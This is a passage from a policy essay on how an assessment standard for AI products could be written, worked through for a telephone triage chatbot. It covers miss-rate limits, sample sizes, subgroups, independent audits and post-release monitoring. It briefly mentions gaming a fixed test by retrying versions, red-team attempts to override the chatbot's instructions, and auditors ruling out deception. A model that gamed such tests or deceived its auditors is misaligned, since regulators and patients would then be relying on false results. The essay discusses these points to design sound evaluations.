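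But companies don't all want the same thing. An expert from a small firm told Gornet that smaller companies generally prefer specific instructions, probably because they can't afford to work out their own method and defend it. Some experts from outside industry also supported process standards, either because they considered the technology unready or didn't trust a committee to settle questions of rights. NIST's guidance and the FDA's regulation are also flexible, even though government agencies wrote them. Industry influence is most plausible as an explanation for the European committee's approach and frontier developers' own frameworks.

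A lack of commercial incentive may be a simpler and more important reason. One of Gornet's interviewees pointed out that telephone companies need common standards because a phone that can't call other phones is useless, whereas most AI products work well alone. Standards projects usually begin when enough organisations, mostly companies, see value in them, according to *Generative AI and international standardization*. Every company that obtains a management certificate can use it to win customers, but a pass mark would mean that some products fail. Even NIST's face recognition tables, which vendors join willingly, rank products without failing any of them. Few companies have a reason to propose a pass mark unless a government or a large buyer insists on one.

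### The case for waiting

Standardizing a test too early could also do harm. Suppose that in 2024 a committee had required health chatbots to score 80% on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The test would have been cheap and easy to repeat, but chatbots in the Oxford-led trial could reach that score and still fail most of their users. The requirement might well stay in force until 2029 or later, by which time companies would have built their products and paperwork around it.

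The problem could also go unnoticed for a long time. A paper written for NIST, *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024), cites the agency's finding that most standards bodies don't track the impact of their standards after completing them.

Developers would also optimise for the test, and they wouldn't need to cheat. Imagine a fixed test with 100 cases and a pass mark of 95, and a product that handles 90% of such cases correctly. It has about a 5.8% chance of passing on one attempt. If the developer tries 20 versions that are equally good but make independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is

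$$1-(1-0.058)^{20}\approx 0.70$$

The version that passes is no better than the other 19. NIST's four-month wait allows three attempts a year, which would lower the chance of a pass to about 16%.

This is a strong argument against a public set of questions that developers can attempt as often as they like, but a weaker one against assessment standards in general, because a standard could limit attempts or require developers to report them.

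Bisconti and Galisai propose a way to standardise assessment without making any particular test permanent. General standards would describe families of test methods, the structure of the evidence and how to report uncertainty. Separate documents for each sector would set the thresholds. For example, a general standard could explain how to test a system on unfamiliar inputs, while a medical one could set the minimum sensitivity for triage and a railway one could set different limits. Laboratories would have to show that the measured properties stay stable when conditions vary in a controlled way, rather than reproduce identical outputs. The people trying to break the system would work independently of its developers, and the provider would list any untested functions.

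ISO/IEC 19795 already does some of this, since it has rules for choosing people and samples but doesn't prescribe a set of faces. These rules still apply even though developers have replaced much of the underlying technology since 2006. Similar rules for the sepsis model could have required Epic to validate it at an outside hospital and count only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis. The model's weakness would then probably have been discovered before hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic could still have chosen the hospital and decided how to design the model.

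However, a company could follow all these rules and honestly report that its stroke software misses 30% of strokes. NTIA says standards that measure risk without limiting it are less likely to become outdated, but the public can't assume a compliant product is acceptably safe. Separate legal requirements have to determine what is acceptably safe.

Even so, the honestly reported 30% miss rate would be useful to a hospital if a rival product missed only 10% in a comparable test. A regulator would also need comparable results to choose a limit that good products can meet. But good measurements don't produce a limit by themselves. NIST has tested commercial face recognition software since 2002, yet British police chiefs still had no limit from an outside body to follow when they chose their threshold in 2024.

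## What an assessment standard would have to specify

An assessment standard has to specify both a measurement and a limit. AI law usually leaves both to industry, as El Filali and Bedar observe in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026). The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to follow "standardised protocols and tools" but doesn't name any.

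Suppose a company wants to sell a health-line chatbot that asks adult callers about their symptoms and sorts the callers into three groups: emergency, doctor or self-care. BS 30440, the British framework for medical AI, covers products like this but sets no limits. A full standard would have to settle about fifteen matters, some routine and some politically awkward.

### The product, its users and its hazards

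The developer first has to identify exactly what it tested. For the triage chatbot, that means the speech-recognition software, the language model, the company's instructions to the model and the settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also tells evaluators to record which provider serves the model, because different providers can run the same model with "materially different capabilities". If the triage company rents its model, the standard should require a contract that guarantees notice of changes. Without one, the company can't know whether the test report still describes its product.

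The standard would next have to specify the intended purpose, which here is to take calls from adults about their own symptoms, at any hour, in English or through an interpreter. Foreseeable misuse includes parents calling about a child, and a health service dismissing the nurses who were supposed to take over difficult calls. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* notes that some tests represent typical users and others represent specialists or malicious users, so a report should state which users its tests represent.

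Published failures are a good source of hazards to test for. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health chatbot 60 written cases in 16 variants each. In a case describing a severe asthma attack, the chatbot identified a sign of failing breathing but gave reasons to discount it. When friends or relatives played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases shifted in 13.3% of responses, compared with 3.3% otherwise. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner linking to a suicide helpline appeared in all 16 responses, but in none of the 16 after the researchers added normal laboratory results.

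A standard for health lines could list such failures, much as UL 4600 does for driverless vehicles. It could also include failures specific to telephones, such as misheard words and callers who hang up early. The developer would then match each failure with a control and a test.

### What counts as a missed emergency

The most important measure is the share of emergencies that the chatbot fails to recognise, but a careless definition can make it meaningless. Published rates of undertriage (advice that isn't urgent enough) range from 0.04% to 10% for telephone services. According to *Factors associated with undertriage in patients*, these rates are hard to compare because definitions and procedures differ.

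A standard would have to specify the denominator of the undertriage rate. If 2% of callers have an emergency and the chatbot misses half of those emergencies, it has undertriaged only 1% of all callers, and the company could truthfully advertise an undertriage rate of 1%.

The definition of an emergency matters just as much. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, matched 98,946 calls to England's NHS 111 health line with hospital records for the next 24 hours. These callers had already passed a first assessment, which sends the more obvious emergencies straight to hospital. Their data support at least three definitions:

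| Definition of an emergency | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Needed immediate or very urgent care on reaching the emergency department | 3,003 | 3% |
| Admitted to hospital | 7,931 | 8% |
| Went to the emergency department or was admitted | 20,745 | 21% |

None of these is ideal. Whether people go to hospital depends partly on what the health line told them, and 59% of the admitted patients went home within a day. The standard could instead have a panel of emergency doctors review the call and the hospital record and decide whether waiting would have endangered the caller.

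The standard also has to justify how testers obtain the chatbot's answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health choose one of four lettered options, from home care to the emergency department, and it chose too low a level of care in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the forced choice caused some failures. In tests of five leading models, natural conversation raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and the models handled a diabetic emergency correctly in every trial. These results don't establish how often ChatGPT Health fails in ordinary use, but they suggest testing the triage chatbot as callers will use it, by voice and with follow-up questions.

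### The comparator

The obvious comparison is with whoever answers the phone now. On NHS 111, call handlers without medical training make the first assessment with the help of software, and clinicians, usually nurses, then reassess about half of the patients. Sexton and colleagues' figures show how differently the two groups err:

| | Call handlers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Later went to an emergency department: rated as needing care within six hours | 93.5% | 80.4% |
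| Did not go: rated as needing care within one hour | 34.6% | 2.3% |

Call handlers miss fewer urgent cases than clinicians but raise many more false alarms. Of the 3,003 callers who turned out to need immediate or very urgent care, clinicians had judged that 493 (16%) could wait more than six hours. In Denmark, a panel of doctors assessed 1,294 recorded calls for *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* and found clinically relevant undertriage in 3.7% of those handled by nurses and 7.3% of those handled by general practitioners.

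The figures don't all use the same denominator, and some callers get worse after hanging up through no one's mistake. Even so, requiring a chatbot to miss fewer than 1% of emergencies would probably hold it to a stricter limit than the people it replaced. That could be justified, because a chatbot can repeat one mistake with every caller. But if it missed 3% of emergencies where the existing service missed 10%, rejecting it would leave callers worse off. Testing both on the same calls would show which one misses fewer emergencies.

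"As good as a nurse" is also too vague. In the English data, the odds of a possible miss were about 16 times as high for clinicians near the worst end of the range as for those near the best. The standard would have to name a level, such as the average nurse or the best tenth of nurses.

### Setting the limits

Suppose the health ministry decides that the chatbot must miss fewer than 1% of emergencies, with 95% confidence. By the zero-failure rule, the number of emergencies $n$ in a test with no misses must satisfy

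$$0.99^n \le 0.05$$

which gives 299. If the plan allows up to three misses, the test needs about 775 emergencies. Either plan gives a chatbot that misses exactly 1% about a 5% chance of passing, but they treat better products very differently:

| True miss rate | Chance of passing: 299 cases, no misses | Chance of passing: 775 cases, up to three misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 46% |
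| 0.2% | 55% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% |

A chatbot that misses only one emergency in 1,000 would fail the 299-case test about a quarter of the time. The company could choose either plan, but only before testing. If it could start with 299 cases and extend the test to 775 after a miss, a chatbot exactly on the limit would have about an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. The international network describes registering a plan in advance as best practice.

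The standard also needs a limit on false alarms, because a chatbot that sent everybody to hospital would never miss an emergency. *Identifying performance indicators to measure overall performance of telephone triage*, a review of the research, also stresses the balance between catching emergencies and avoiding false alarms. Suppose the limit is 10% of callers without an emergency. In 15,000 calls, about 300 callers would have an emergency, and the chatbot could send up to 1,470 of the others to hospital. At that limit, about five in six of the people it sent there wouldn't need to go. A country with crowded hospitals might prefer 3%. The standard should also limit how often the chatbot tells callers who need a doctor that they can look after themselves.

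On a line with a million calls a year, 20,000 callers would have an emergency, and the 1% limit would allow up to 200 missed emergencies. A ministry or medical regulator should decide openly whether to accept that number, because the developer has too much to gain from a looser limit.

### Finding enough emergencies

If 2% of callers have an emergency, a sample needs about 15,000 calls to include 299 emergencies. A national service can supply that many, since NHS 111 triages more than 50,000 calls a day. Establishing what was wrong with each caller is harder.

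One shortcut is to start with hospital emergencies and trace them back to their calls. This would cost much less, but it would miss the failures that matter most, in which people stayed at home because the health line told them to. Recorded calls also contain answers only to the questions a human asked. An assessor can use them to test how the chatbot sorts a given set of facts, but not whether it would have asked about a symptom such as arm pain.

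Even a very large set of records can come from the wrong people. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) evaluated language models on the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek emergency department, all of whom had already reached a hospital.

The cases must also be independent, so a standard should count different patients rather than repeated runs. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, the chatbot's 64 responses to emergencies came from four written cases about only two conditions, asthma and a complication of diabetes. The chatbot failed in 33 of those responses (52%), and 28 of the failures were in asthma cases. In an extra test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke, it made no such errors in 128 responses. The 52% failure rate therefore depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers picked.

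Recent studies often use about 50 cases. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 for *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, including borderline and deliberately misleading ones. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged four of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. Results like these are enough to fail a product, since a chatbot that met the 1% limit would very rarely miss four cases in 50. But 50 cases are too few to show that a product meets the limit, because even if it missed none, its true miss rate could still be almost 6%.

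A random sample can miss rare, dangerous conditions. If a deadly condition accounts for one emergency in 500, a random sample of 299 emergencies has a 55% chance of containing no case of it. The standard should also require a set of cases of such conditions, with the results reported separately so that they don't distort the main result.

The company also needs separate cases for improving the chatbot. The international network suggests reserving 20% to 30% of test items for the final evaluation, but adds that the absolute numbers usually matter more than the percentages. Applying those percentages strictly would mean collecting 1,000 to 1,500 emergencies in total to keep 299 for the final evaluation.

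### Subgroups

An average miss rate of 0.5% could hide a much higher rate among older people, whose heart attacks can cause unusual symptoms. Testing each of six groups against the same 1% limit takes 6 × 299 = 1,794 emergencies, or about 90,000 calls if the groups are equally large. Finding 299 emergencies in a group that makes up only 5% of callers would take about 300,000 calls.

Requiring six perfect scores would also reject good products. A chatbot that truly misses 0.1% of emergencies in every group would have a 17% chance of passing all six tests. Testing 775 cases per group and allowing up to three misses in each would raise its chance to about 95%, but would require 4,650 emergencies in total. A looser limit for each group would require fewer cases. At 3%, for example, 99 cases per group would be enough if there were no misses, but someone would have to justify the looser limit to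 the members of a small group.

A small test that finds "no significant difference" doesn't show that there is no difference. ChatGPT Health undertriaged Black patients in 17.0% of cases and white patients in 14.3%. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but the true gap could have been anywhere from about 8 points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them.

### Real callers and hostile ones

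The Oxford-led trial showed that testing a chatbot alone isn't enough. The standard should require tests with ordinary adults who play callers, followed by real calls monitored by a nurse who could step in whenever the chatbot was about to miss an emergency. These supervised calls are probably also the best source for the 299 emergencies, because the chatbot asks its own questions. Testers should record what callers do next as well as what the chatbot tells them.

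Adversarial testing looks for ways the chatbot can fail. Testers could exaggerate symptoms to get an ambulance sooner, play down a relative's chest pain, or try to override the chatbot's instructions. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors assessed 888 answers to 222 questions and found 5% to 13% of them unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Those models are now out of date. Failures that testers deliberately provoke shouldn't count towards the 1% limit. The standard can instead specify the amount of testing, for example 200 hours by people outside the development team, and require the company to fix and retest every life-threatening failure they find.

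The confidence calculation accounts only for chance variation in which cases were sampled. It doesn't account for missing hospital records, disagreement among doctors about what was an emergency, or the possibility that the chatbot may answer the same caller differently another day. A report should give the result twice, once without the unclear cases and once counting every unclear case as a miss. If the chatbot passes only when the unclear cases are left out, the assessor needs to resolve them before approving it.

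### Who may assess it

AI research offers few audits to copy. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that cover whole AI systems, found that over 66% of them were concepts or proposals, most lacked an external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that internal audits depend on the goodwill of the organisation that carries them out.

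The most detailed proposal for outside assessment, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), covers frontier models and defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to do this. The proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry.

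The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, is more cautious, describing outside assessments as a complement to developers' own work "where appropriate". Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because developers would have to submit to the audits and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI. Independent assessment should be compulsory for a chatbot that decides who goes to hospital, as it already is for many medical devices.

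The triage team would need an emergency doctor, a statistician and somebody who knows how language models fail. Software can help them, but *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) requires a named person with the authority to withhold approval to issue the opinion. It also calls for auditors to report their own detection and false-flag rates together where these have been measured, since software that flags everything catches every error. These rates matter when a result is close to the limit. If a checking program catches nine in ten misses and raises no false flags, a measured miss rate of 0.95% means a true rate of about 1.06%, which is over the limit, so the chatbot fails.

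### What the report contains

Studies of health chatbots already have a reporting guideline. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies and found that fewer than 40% gave basic details such as the date of the queries or the number of prompts. Its checklist, based on votes from 531 people, has 12 items and 39 subitems. It covers the model's identity, how researchers developed the prompts, what they counted as a correct answer, the sample size and whether others can get the data. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* adds details that matter for agents, such as which tools the system could use and what resources the testers had.

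The checklist sets no limits, but a common format would let a hospital compare two triage chatbots without reading two differently organised reports.

Some details, including the test cases, have to stay private. The solution in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, would also work here. The developer leaves sensitive details out of the public report but gives them to an independent third party, whose statement appears in the report.

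### Retesting and monitoring

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For the triage chatbot, a new language model, a new language or an extension to children would require a full retest, while a small change to the wording might need only a repeat of the stored cases. Bisconti and Galisai recommend setting these rules in advance, so that the company cannot decide after each update that the change was minor. If the chatbot fails and the company repairs it, the retest needs fresh cases, because the company may have tailored the repair to the old ones.

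After release, the health service could match calls with hospital records every month. In the English data, 1.5% of callers were admitted to hospital within 24 hours after clinicians had rated them as needing same-day care or something less urgent. Not all of those ratings were mistakes, but each would be worth reviewing.

The standard should also specify what result triggers an investigation. Suppose the chatbot takes 1,000 calls a day, and about 600 callers a month have an emergency. At a miss rate of 1%, the health service should expect six misses a month. An alarm set at 12 misses a month would go off by chance in about 2% of months. If the miss rate rose to 3%, the alarm would have almost a 95% chance of going off in the first month.

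Individual incidents need faster reporting. The company should report a death or serious injury within days and preserve the records. Bisconti and Galisai suggest keeping tamper-proof logs of inputs, outputs, the model version and any action the system took, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

### The regulator's file

All this evidence should reach the regulator as a connected argument, like a safety case. The triage company's file might look like this:

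| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claims | Version 4.1 misses fewer than 1% of emergencies and sends at most 10% of other callers to hospital, for adults who don't need an interpreter |
| Evidence | No misses among 299 emergencies in each of five groups; 8% false alarms; reports on supervised calls and adversarial tests |
| Known gaps | Only 120 emergencies among callers with an interpreter; few cases of rare conditions; no calls from a flu season |
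| Raw results | Every test call, the chatbot's answer, the doctors' verdicts, and a list of excluded calls with reasons |
| Access for retesting | A frozen copy of version 4.1 and a telephone number that the regulator can call without notice |
| Change plan | Expected updates, the test and limit for each, and the changes that need new approval |

The claim excludes callers with an interpreter because a miss rate of almost 2.5% is still possible after 120 emergencies without a miss. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a general rule that a claim can be only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs. Excellent results from typed conversations, for instance, wouldn't support a claim about telephone calls if nobody had tested the speech recognition. The rule gives developers a reason to disclose gaps, since they can narrow the claim and keep the rest of it.

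But a narrower claim is useful only if the product's use is limited to match it. The health line would have to route callers who use an interpreter to a nurse, and the file should describe how.

### What the regulator could check itself

A regulator could check the study without repeating all of it. It could recalculate the results from the raw data and have its own doctors review 60 randomly chosen verdicts. If the company's panel had got 5% of all its verdicts wrong, that sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one error. The regulator could also run hidden cases on the frozen copy, much as NIST does with sequestered data, and check that the version callers reach gives matching answers.

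Secret test calls would be harder to game. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, people posing as patients phoned 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres without being detected. On average, staff asked only 21% of the questions they should have, and they reached the right outcome in 58% of calls. The cases were of low or moderate urgency, which staff tend to judge less accurately than clear emergencies. A regulator could test the chatbot this way every month. With sixty emergency scripts, it would probably detect a miss rate of 5%, but it couldn't confirm one below 1%.

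Outsiders can therefore check fairly easily how the chatbot behaves in use. It is much harder to check whether the company left inconvenient calls out of its data, and the regulator needs the power to inspect the health line's original records to do so.

### General and sector standards

A committee couldn't write all of this for every AI product at once. Bisconti and Galisai's division between general methods and sector limits answers this well. In their version for triage, the medical standard would also require the system's stated confidence to be reliable across demographic groups. Applied to every item, the division might look like this:

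| Item | General standard | Standard for telephone triage |
|---|---|---|
| Product version | Components and settings to record | Speech recognition, medical database |
| Purpose and misuse | Duty to state both | Adults only; what to do when a parent calls |
| Hazards | Method for finding them | List of dangerous conditions and known failures |
| Measures | Duty to show validity | Definition of a missed emergency |
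| Comparator | Rules for a fair comparison | Nurses and call handlers on the same calls |
| Acceptance criteria | Fixed before testing, with a confidence level | 1% of emergencies; 10% false alarms |
| Test data | Unseen, independent cases | Consecutive calls, checked against hospital records |
| Subgroups | Separate results with uncertainty | Which groups, and their limits |
| Real users | When a test needs people | Supervised live calls |
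| Adversarial testing | Independent testers, stated effort | Misleading and suicidal callers |
| Uncertainty | Formulas and rules for missing data | Callers with an unknown outcome |
| Assessor | Independence and disclosure | An emergency doctor on the team |
| Report | Common template | Misses by condition |
| Retesting | Decision rule fixed in advance | New medical guidelines as a trigger |
| Monitoring and incidents | Logs and reporting deadlines | Monthly matching with hospital records |

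The general column could apply to hiring software or a scaffolding inspector with few changes, and committees could write most of it now. A medical authority would have to set the figures in the other column. Bisconti and Galisai warn that authorities on each side may assume the other is responsible for a particular control, so the standards would have to name the authority responsible for each control.

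Brundage and colleagues instead want auditors to be able to define the measures and criteria themselves. This makes sense for frontier models, because no sector exists to set them, but for triage it would again make results incomparable. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asks for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI in an appendix to NIST's general testing standard.

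Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that fixed standards can do harm because AI changes too fast and developers may learn the tests. They propose a permanent board to maintain audit standards, as other safety-critical industries have, and want audits to cover the development process as well as the product. The argument about speed is strong for frontier models but weaker for triage, because the symptoms of a heart attack don't change when a company updates its software. A board could still help with triage by keeping the 1% limit stable while replacing test cases and adding new kinds of attack every few months.

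Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, also want to examine process and results together. Their method combines interviews with everyone from managers to affected people, a scale of good practice and a template for the final report. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and the early results were encouraging. Interviews would suit the triage chatbot too, because a nurse may know that callers hang up when the questions take too long, but assessors would still need to count missed emergencies.

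### The cost for small firms

In the trial at Kenyan clinics, the language model cost about $0.04 per patient. At that price, 15,000 calls would cost $600. Most of the expense would be doctors' time. If two doctors each spent ten minutes on every call, they would need 5,000 hours in total, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person.

Matching calls with hospital records first, then reviewing the 299 emergencies and 1,000 other calls chosen at random, would take about 430 hours. But even if the doctors found no emergencies among the 1,000, about 44 could remain undetected among the 14,700 callers without a recorded emergency, enough to overturn a passing result. The doctors would also have to look for warning signs among callers whom the chatbot hadn't sent to hospital.

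A large company can meet a demanding standard more easily than a start-up with ten employees, so such a standard could protect big companies from competition. But Kim and colleagues point out that many organisations lack the resources to design an assessment of their own. With a standard, a small firm would at least know what to do, and hospitals would no longer each ask it for different evidence.

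The best way to cut the cost is to share it. A national health service could collect the calls and doctors' verdicts once, keep them secret and use them to test every company's chatbot. It could also run supervised calls to check how each chatbot interviews people. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund for assessments. For triage, a fee based on sales would mean that the larger suppliers pay most of the cost.

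Exempting small firms from the limit would be a mistake, because a heart attack is just as deadly when a start-up's chatbot misses it. A firm that can't yet afford the full test could sell a more modest product, in which the chatbot collects the symptoms and a nurse decides where the caller should go. The firm would still have to show that the chatbot reports the symptoms accurately and doesn't sway the nurse towards the wrong decision.
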